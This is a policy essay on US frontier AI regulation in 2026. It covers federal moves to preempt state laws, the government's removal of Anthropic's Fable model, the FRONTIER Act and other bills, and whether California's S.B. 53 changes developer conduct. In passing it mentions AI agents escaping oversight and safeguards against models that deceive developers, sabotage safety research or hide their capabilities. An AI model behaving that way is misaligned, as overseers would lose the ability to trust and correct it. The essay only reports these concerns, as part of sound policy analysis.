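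In March the agency's head, Arielle Roth, delayed the guidance to read the many comments and meet state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). She later promised it by the end of the summer. On 3 September the agency issued a notice that put some of the money toward a new round of construction for homes the first round had missed. The notice left all other uses, and which states' AI laws disqualify them, to "subsequent guidance." The new round alone could take nine months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). On 4 September the agency said further guidance wasn't coming right away, Neenan (2026) reports in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. At the end of the month six senators, two of them Republicans (Susan Collins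 of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana), wrote to Lutnick and Roth asking for it, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

The record of the three frontier states offers little evidence that the threat to their funding influenced legislators. While it stood, New York enacted its final text in March 2026 and Illinois passed a stricter law than either of the others. A threat can work without being carried out, and an undefined one might even work better, since a legislator can't tell which bill would cost the state its money. If this threat had an effect, it was most likely on Governor Hochul's decision to trade away the RAISE Act's release ban, which she announced eight days after Trump signed the order. But the industry was also pressing her, and she could have vetoed the bill outright.

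Under the same section, every agency must consider putting similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Each agreement would suspend a state law much as the moratorium would have done. But agencies have no deadline, and they need only "determine whether" they may impose such a condition, so an agency that decides it may not has still complied with the order.

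#### The two commissions

The FCC's task comes closest to the subject of the state frontier laws. The order tells the commission to consider national rules on what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override any state rules that clash with them. Unlike the moratorium, this would replace state rules with a federal one, covering the same kind of disclosure that S.B. 53 and its imitators require. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the day after the signing that the agency would begin (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Trade associations backed an FCC inquiry into state AI laws, while a group of state attorneys general led by Colorado's, Phil Weiser, told the commission to stay out of the issue. Weiser also threatened to sue over the order, in what would have been his 51st lawsuit against the administration. The FCC has until 90 days after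 Commerce publishes its list, so it has no fixed deadline until then.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to explain when its statute overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs." The theory is that a model made less truthful deceives its users, and that a state can't require what federal law forbids. The FTC also missed its deadline, but it later proposed a policy statement, which was open for comment until 31 July 2026. Under the proposal, the agency would also pursue companies that secretly steer a model's answers toward an agenda the user didn't ask for, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

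The FTC used Colorado's law as its example, saying it "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. Colorado had already repealed the law by then, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The California, New York and Illinois laws don't require developers to change a model's answers, so the FTC's statement would not affect them even if the agency made it final and the courts accepted it.

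#### The carve-outs, and the recommendations of March 2026

The order's last instruction was to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. Supporters of the order often cite these exemptions, which clearly respond to Blackburn's defection. But the exemptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. The task force may still sue over a child-safety law, and Commerce may still list one. The order does not name frontier safety as an exemption, although it allows for "other topics."

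The White House delivered the four-page recommendations in March. It treated AI development as inherently interstate and asked Congress to keep states from regulating it, while leaving states their general powers to police fraud and protect children. This is close to Frazier's division between development and use, and it would end all three frontier laws. Axios called the document "more a list of priorities than a concrete, prescriptive plan," and doubted that Republicans could fit everything the White House wanted into a bill that Democrats would support. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft followed in June. A Senate draft in September would override state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Both drafts include much more federal regulation than the White House had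 asked for, which suggests how much is needed to win Democratic votes.

Congress passed neither before the November elections. In the Senate's last week in session before the elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity bills, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

### Pressure without a statute

The administration's most practical tool may be phone calls. White House officials have been calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, which Axios described as a "whack-a-mole approach" standing in for a national policy. These calls cost nothing and need no legal theory, but they work best on politicians who need the president's goodwill. They are less likely to work in California, New York and Illinois, whose governors are Democrats who oppose him.

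Political groups on both sides of the argument have also raised money. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Both sums were for AI politics in general, so they are only upper limits on what each group had for the fight over preemption at that point.

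The states have meanwhile kept legislating. Six months after the order, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that legislatures were "increasingly" doing what Trump had warned them not to do. They had retreated from broad laws on bias, which some of their own governors had vetoed or derailed as too onerous, in favor of narrower bills on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI, and catastrophic risk. On 1 December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, released a survey of the year. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, describes interest from both parties.

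## The case for one federal regime in place of, or above, state law

Congress passed no law for frontier developers in 2026, but in June federal officials made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to restrict the release of another. People who want a federal regime disagree about whether it should replace state law or sit above it, but many of them see the June interventions as the reason to create one.

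### What federal officials did in June

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, which let officials examine a model before release but not stop it, were the mildest of the federal measures.

The administration was alarmed by Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, and in early June Trump signed an order that took the same approach. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order's tasks for agencies included setting up a clearinghouse where the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others would help companies find and patch such flaws.

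The order also called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their frontier models before release. Bullock describes this as an NSA-led program to evaluate how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Early access lasts up to 30 days, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the national security law publication Lawfare. Both the clearinghouse and the framework were voluntary, and the order disclaimed any mandatory license. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump couldn't have imposed one without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

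On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic." It did not apply to Americans, but Bullock writes that it forced Anthropic to end all public access, presumably because the company could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Both models were available again on 1 July.

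On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI said it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI called this the best route to a wider release, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default."

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

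### Licensing without a licensing law

No American statute requires a frontier developer to get permission before it acts, as a licensing system would. Bullock, writing in Lawfare, still calls the June directive a "de facto licensing regime," and Lawfare's October article uses nearly the same phrase in its title. Developers learned in June that the government could take a model off the market after release, and no published rule specified which capabilities would lead it to do so. A cautious company will therefore ask the government first, which is most of what a license involves.

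According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank writer argued when Trump signed the order that the "voluntary" testing program would work in practice as compulsory preapproval. He saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

By the four-question test, the Fable directive is the strongest control any American government has yet imposed on a frontier developer. It changed which models the public could use, which no state law has done. Its weak point is its legal basis, which Bullock calls potentially questionable. He also objects that Anthropic got no due process. He doesn't claim that the decision itself was wrong, since that depends on how serious the flaw in Fable was, which people disagree about.

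A contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, an "arbitrary, post-hoc system," and suspects that officials were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. He may be wrong about the motive, but when officials act without published standards, neither they nor a company they have quarreled with can show whether they treated it fairly. Anthropic itself held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a better process.

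Bullock concludes that without legislation, national security agencies will keep deciding case by case, with whatever powers they can find. This is a persuasive argument for a federal statute, but it doesn't show that the statute should displace state law. California's S.B. 53 had been in force for five months by June, and nothing suggests that it hindered the Commerce Department. Congress could give the department proper powers without preempting the states.

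Preemption is in the bills as part of a political compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Mythos convinced her that the danger was urgent, accepting preemption in exchange for federal oversight.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan published their first attempt, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June to get comments before introducing a bill. Much of it covered other subjects, such as AI education and layoffs.

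The draft's frontier provisions followed the state laws closely. They would have required large developers to publish a safety framework, frontier developers to issue transparency reports, and both to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws and finds it stricter in some ways and looser in others. The draft's definition of an incident didn't require that anyone be hurt, so it could have covered a theft of model weights that the states' definitions miss. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, and the draft gave companies 15 days to report, as California does, rather than the 72 hours allowed by New York and Illinois. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

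The bigger change was to let the federal government set standards. State laws list the subjects a framework must cover but let the developer decide what it contains. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have prescribed the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and transparency reports. Licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, would have checked every six months whether a large developer was following the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois's audit law covers only compliance. CAISI would have run the system, and its director could have ordered extra audits after an incident.

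CAISI's power to act on an unfavorable audit was less clear. Bullock points out that it could have fined a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might have been free to ignore the auditor's advice. He also thinks the whistleblower section added little, because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws already protect, and not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

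He still judged it the best federal framework anyone had publicly proposed, but thought that enacting it as written would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

### What "specifically regulating" would sweep away

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after a model's release.

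Nobody doubted that the draft would preempt the three frontier laws. A fact sheet from Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, though Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The fact sheet also named a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated content.

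The dispute was over whether the clause would also reach other state laws. A few commentators thought it would reach only the three frontier laws and future ones like them. Bullock wrote that if this were clearly so, most of the AI safety community would probably have dropped its opposition, because giving up state transparency, reporting and audit laws for stronger federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise." But he didn't think a court would read the clause so narrowly.

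Bullock's argument starts with the phrase "specifically regulating," which no existing preemption statute uses, so judges would have no direct precedent. The phrase is narrower than "relating to," which covers any state law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates," the wording of the federal spam email law, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject in their text. Bullock expects judges to look past a law's wording to its effect, as they have before. Federal law bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. When California instead banned the sale of certain pork, the Supreme Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and was preempted.

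The draft also used "development" broadly, to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. On Bullock's reading, the draft would therefore preempt any state law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they train or test a model, even if the law nominally regulated something else.

Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm in conversations with children. If a company can comply by putting a filter between the model and the child, the law has a good chance of surviving preemption. If filters don't work well enough and the company has to retrain the model, the same law looks more like a regulation of development. Whether it survives would then depend on an engineering question that legislators never considered, and the answer could change from one year to the next.

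Bullock was nearly certain that the clause would preempt several laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, including a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and the weaker law that replaced Colorado's AI act. He was unsure about the many state laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's. The Future of Privacy Forum is less definite but identifies the same difficulty. Many state laws don't separate development from deployment, so a clause that treats the two differently will split individual laws.

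He was more worried about laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models would be more dangerous and legislators more willing to act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose preemption. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption "a generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Some conservatives also objected to preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

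### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both versions, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

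The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, and sorts them into tiers by spending as well as revenue. It defines a "large frontier developer" differently from the states, as a company that over the past three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue could therefore fall outside the state framework duties and still have federal ones. A "very large" developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

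The bill would require every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as an incident whether or not anyone was hurt, and it restores the incident category for models that deceive their developers. Officials would get much better feedback than they do under the state laws, which mostly require reports only after an injury. Developers would also have to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

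Large developers would register every year, publish a framework and follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check that they had. These duties are close to those in Illinois's law, but a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, a company could no longer comply by promising very little.

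Very large developers would also have to permanently engage a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as leaving a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This test is strange because a model that promised to cure several diseases could carry a very large risk and still pass, and because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

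The verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or plans to do about each recommended correction, and the verifier has a week to say whether that is adequate. Bullock's complaint about the June draft still mostly applies here. The Under Secretary may write rules on when correction becomes mandatory, but the bill lists only failing to answer the verifier as an offense, not failing to make the correction.

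Bullock feared that auditors would compete to be lenient. To prevent this, the bill relies on licenses, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are still independent of the industry. A verifier must lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it caught the problem and the developer ignored it. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

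The office in charge looks weak for the job. *Congress moves at tech pace* and other commentary welcomed the faster reporting and the public registry, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and that the bill never mentions CAISI. The bill also drops the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorized for CAISI. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but these are meant to cover only the registry. The best argument for federal control is that Washington can build expertise that no state can afford, and this version of the bill doesn't fund it.

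The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned when he vetoed S.B. 1047, only Congress could bring them under the law.

#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." No state law gives any official this power. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a 90-day final order that could be renewed on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

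This section is largely a response to the Fable episode. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and what would end it, tell Congress within three days, and hold a hearing if the developer asked for one. The bill also bars any federal official, "including the President," from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, and a developer could sue to stop such an attempt.

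These protections have limits. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so the Secretary could have kept Fable offline for the same 19 days before any judge considered the merits. The Secretary could also skip the advance warning by stating in writing that the danger was too urgent. "Imminent catastrophic risk" means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a present risk of a disaster is much easier to find than an impending disaster, so the word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it seems to.

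The exclusivity rule also depends on the reason officials give. An administration that wanted to use export controls again could say its purpose was to keep a model away from foreign rivals. The developer would then have to persuade a court that fear of catastrophe was a substantial part of the motive.

Even so, Anthropic would have been better off in June had this bill been in force, because it would have known what it was accused of and what it had to fix. The bill also comes closer than S.B. 53 to meeting all four conditions for a full control action. Its emergency orders supply the constraint that disclosure laws lack, though only in the most extreme cases.

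#### Which state duties would survive

The bill replaces the phrase "specifically regulating" with a list of three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It exempts general laws, laws on the use of AI, laws protecting children, and rules on what state governments buy. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the targets.

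The preemption clause would therefore override most of what those three laws require: the published frameworks, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk, the incident reports and Illinois's audit. It would probably override the New York and Illinois registers too, because it mentions registration. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois seem likely to survive, since how a company treats its employees isn't one of the three subjects. Those protections would matter more than before, because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes both that omission and the preemption clause.

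State attorneys general would still have a role in enforcement. They could sign up to receive incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties, but a suit by the U.S. Attorney General over the same violations would pause theirs.

The clause's wording could cause two problems. The sponsors plainly want to displace existing laws, but because the clause says "new," a state could argue that it doesn't cover an obligation dating from 2025. The clause also lists disclosure, auditing and reporting but not bans, so it doesn't obviously cover a state law that forbade the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as S.B. 1047 would have done. Read literally, it would displace the mildest state laws without expressly blocking the harshest, though courts might still find that a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

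It is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had said he could accept, except that it never expires. The June draft would have returned the states' powers after three years.

The narrower clause won some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest AI safety proposal to date" but asked for further changes.

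### Floor or ceiling

The developers also want a federal law. OpenAI published a blueprint for one on 2 June, and Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company had argued since 2024 that frontier safety should be handled at the federal level. Its experience with GPT-5.6 gave it another reason to want a statute, which could replace an informal request with a procedure.

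ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets stricter conditions for preemption. It says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. It therefore calls for a federal law with standards set by the government, real testing before release, independent checks, and a fair procedure for blocking a model. ARI would accept preemption only if Congress provides all of these, and only for the particular functions the federal government takes over.

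By September the group was asking for more. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), it joined Consumer Reports, Encode and others in calling for a strong federal floor that states could still go beyond. The signers cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped oversight, and objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

Uniformity is the main argument for a federal ceiling. A developer with one framework, one auditor and one regulator has less paperwork, and officials in different places can't give it conflicting instructions. But the three state laws already let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard. A good federal law that set a floor could therefore remove much of the duplication without preemption.

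A ceiling would add protection from stricter laws that states haven't passed yet. Developers would value that protection, and Frazier would say that customers in other states should too, since one state's strict law could change the model they use. But Congress has taken years to write its first frontier law and may take years to revise it. A ceiling is safe only if the federal rules are good and officials keep them up to date, and Commerce has little record on either.

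On 19 November, Trahan's revisions moved the bill toward a federal floor, which states could exceed. They would also allow corrective orders and add reporting of near misses. Corrective orders could fill the gap in the July bill between a verifier's advice, which a developer might ignore, and an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe. Near-miss reports would fill a gap in the state laws. But Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start, so a floor puts the bill's Republican support at risk.

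On the same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of their own bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, so at least one House Republican is willing to regulate frontier AI without preemption. The sponsors are still writing the text, and the strength of the emergency power will depend on its details.

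| | What federal officials could order | State frontier duties that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Extra audits; minimum quality for published documents | Almost none for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Framework standards; extra assessments; suspension of a model in an emergency | Probably whistleblower protection; no end date on preemption |
| Trahan's November revisions | Corrective orders | All, with room for stricter ones |
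| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Suspension of a model in an emergency | All, with room for stricter ones |

### Where the bills stand

The June draft never became a bill. The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and was still pending there as of September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record. The SAFE AI Act has an outline but no text.

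In the Senate, a July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, with no computing threshold, so it could cover small but dangerous models that the other bills miss. But a developer might not know whether it was covered until someone had tested its model. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas has proposed a bill on incident reporting alone, which he thinks is more likely to attract both parties, according to PYMNTS. The September Senate draft that Stan reported on is broader and would override state AI laws.

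Any of these that the present Congress doesn't pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. A federal floor would then be more likely to reach a vote, since Democrats will choose which bills come up and many of them opposed preemption when Trahan first accepted it. Democratic control doesn't make a floor likely to become law, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump, who has asked for preemption since 2025, can veto the bill. Democrats who want binding federal rules before 2029 may have to offer him some preemption in return. The July bill's preemption, limited to three listed subjects, is the narrowest that Obernolte has so far put his name to.

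## Whether publishing and reporting duties change what developers do

Like the state laws, the federal bills would require a developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. Only California's law, S.B. 53, is in force, so most of the evidence on whether this approach works comes from that law's first eleven months.

### From promise to penalty

S.B. 53 first requires large developers to put their safety practices in writing. This may be the most useful step for a company that had no framework, because it has to decide what test result would stop a release and who has the authority to stop it. Most leading companies had already done this. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes much of the law as codifying what major companies already claim to do, so that it holds companies to a common standard more than it creates new duties.

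Once the framework is public, outsiders can compare it with the company's behavior. California law now also requires the company to follow it, so the attorney general can sue if the company skips a promised test, which in 2025 would only have been a broken promise. This probably matters most just before a launch, when tests are running late and a rival has just released something. An employee who wants to wait can tell managers that an early release would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than saying it would be embarrassing.

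All of this depends on companies making specific promises, and S.B. 53 gives them a new reason not to, because vague promises now carry less legal risk.

John Bailey defends the approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, because it holds developers to safety commitments they have already made. Bullock, who offered xAI's framework as an example of a company complying while saying very little, is less impressed. But he also calls the law's light touch a good thing, so he and Bailey partly agree.

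Bailey's argument works only if companies don't weaken their promises once they become binding. If companies publish the frameworks they would have written anyway, the state turns voluntary commitments into legal duties with very little added burden. But the state may end up enforcing less than companies had volunteered if they respond to the law by promising less.

Another defense of S.B. 53 doesn't depend on the law changing what developers do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since companies know far more about their models than legislators do. Singer and his coauthors concede that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. They add that, in implementing the law, the state faces a choice about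 how detailed a company's framework must be. Requiring more detail would make it harder for companies to comply by saying very little, but S.B. 53 doesn't clearly give officials the power to set a minimum.

### What the companies published and changed

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the companies' frameworks with the ten subjects that S.B. 53 requires them to cover. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade companies against their own ideas of good practice rather than the law's requirements. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is the fullest account of the leading companies' conduct. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against the companies it monitors, so her interpretations call for more caution than her dates and documents.

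Gallagher's most important example is Anthropic, which had endorsed S.B. 53. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had made detailed commitments to add particular safeguards or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the new document defines tiers of risk but doesn't tie binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept the more detailed document as a voluntary policy.

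In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

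Competition explains the February change better than S.B. 53 does, because the pause was never in the binding document. Even if it had been, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic wrote two documents in direct response to the law, which is evidence against Bailey's position. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimize commitments. A more charitable explanation is that a careful lawyer would advise any company not to take on liability for an experimental policy that it expects to revise. Other companies' lawyers would presumably give the same advice.

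California has some power over the voluntary policy because S.B. 53 bans misleading statements. If Anthropic said it had followed the policy when it hadn't, the attorney general could sue over the statement.

Google may have published a required transparency report a week late. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance." A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.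 If she is right, customers had a new frontier model for seven days before Google published the report that California's S.B. 53 requires at release. Even a week's delay matters because the timing of the report is one of the few things in the law that a company can't adjust by rewriting its own framework.

xAI's conduct in 2025 shows what the law might have changed had it been in force. In August of that year xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Under S.B. 53 that release could have been a straightforward violation, because the promise contained a number and the company exceeded it. A company that wanted to keep its options open would learn from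 this to leave out the number.

Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. Companies were already writing these documents before California required them, so a count of frameworks in 2026 would be poor evidence that the law caused them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came five weeks after S.B. 53 took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it won't release a model rated "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity before putting safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the new model was the first to reach that rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive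 evidence that the model had reached that level but was treating it as high-risk.

OpenAI added some safeguards, including automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced capabilities, but these mostly protect against people misusing the model. The Midas Project accused the company of leaving out safeguards meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said the framework required these too, which would make the release a violation of California law.

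OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. According to its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

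Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored S.B. 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI had set out its interpretation in the system card it released with the model, although it could have amended the framework.

The company also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no proof that the model was dangerous in cybersecurity but assumed that it was. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but concluded from substitute tests that the model fell short of it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

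This makes OpenAI's position look weak, but it doesn't prove a violation. A judge would have to decide what the framework meant, with help from experts who might disagree. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Unless they do the same with safety frameworks, a developer will benefit from writing its framework unclearly.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have taken any public action over the release since. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment, this time for models the company used internally on a large scale.

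Publication helped the critics by letting the Midas Project compare two public documents and make a specific accusation within days of the release. But nobody outside OpenAI had the power to settle the dispute before customers got the model, and no official has publicly settled it in the ten months since. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because S.B. 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

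### What a fine is worth

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute, so it would bring in enough to cover S.B. 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Legislators cut the maximum for the most serious violations from $10 million shortly before passage, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). S.B. 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used in training, which the comparison below assumes to be $1 billion.

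| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| S.B. 53 before the final amendments | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| S.B. 1047, first violation (10 percent) | $100 million | 17.5 hours |
| S.B. 1047, later violations (30 percent) | $300 million | 2 days 5 hours |

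S.B. 1047's fines would have been at least a hundred times larger than S.B. 53's, but they might not have applied to a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, because the bill reserved them for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. S.B. 53 allows fines for breaking a promise even when no harm or imminent threat results.

The fine is also better compared with the gain from a particular violation than with total revenue. Suppose that adding a promised safeguard would delay a release by a week, and that the new model would raise a $50 billion company's annual revenue by 1 percent. The delay would cost about $9.6 million in sales, more than nine times the maximum fine. The company would do better financially to release the model without the safeguard, especially since it would pay the fine only if the attorney general noticed the violation, sued and won.

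A court could change this result by counting each day or each missing safeguard as a separate violation. Until one does, any real pressure to comply has to come mostly from sources other than the fine.

### Reputation, lawsuits and employees

Companies care what people think of their safety practices. Brookings plausibly predicts that transparency reports and risk assessments will become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. If that happens, a developer that lost one large customer over a poor report could easily lose more than $1 million.

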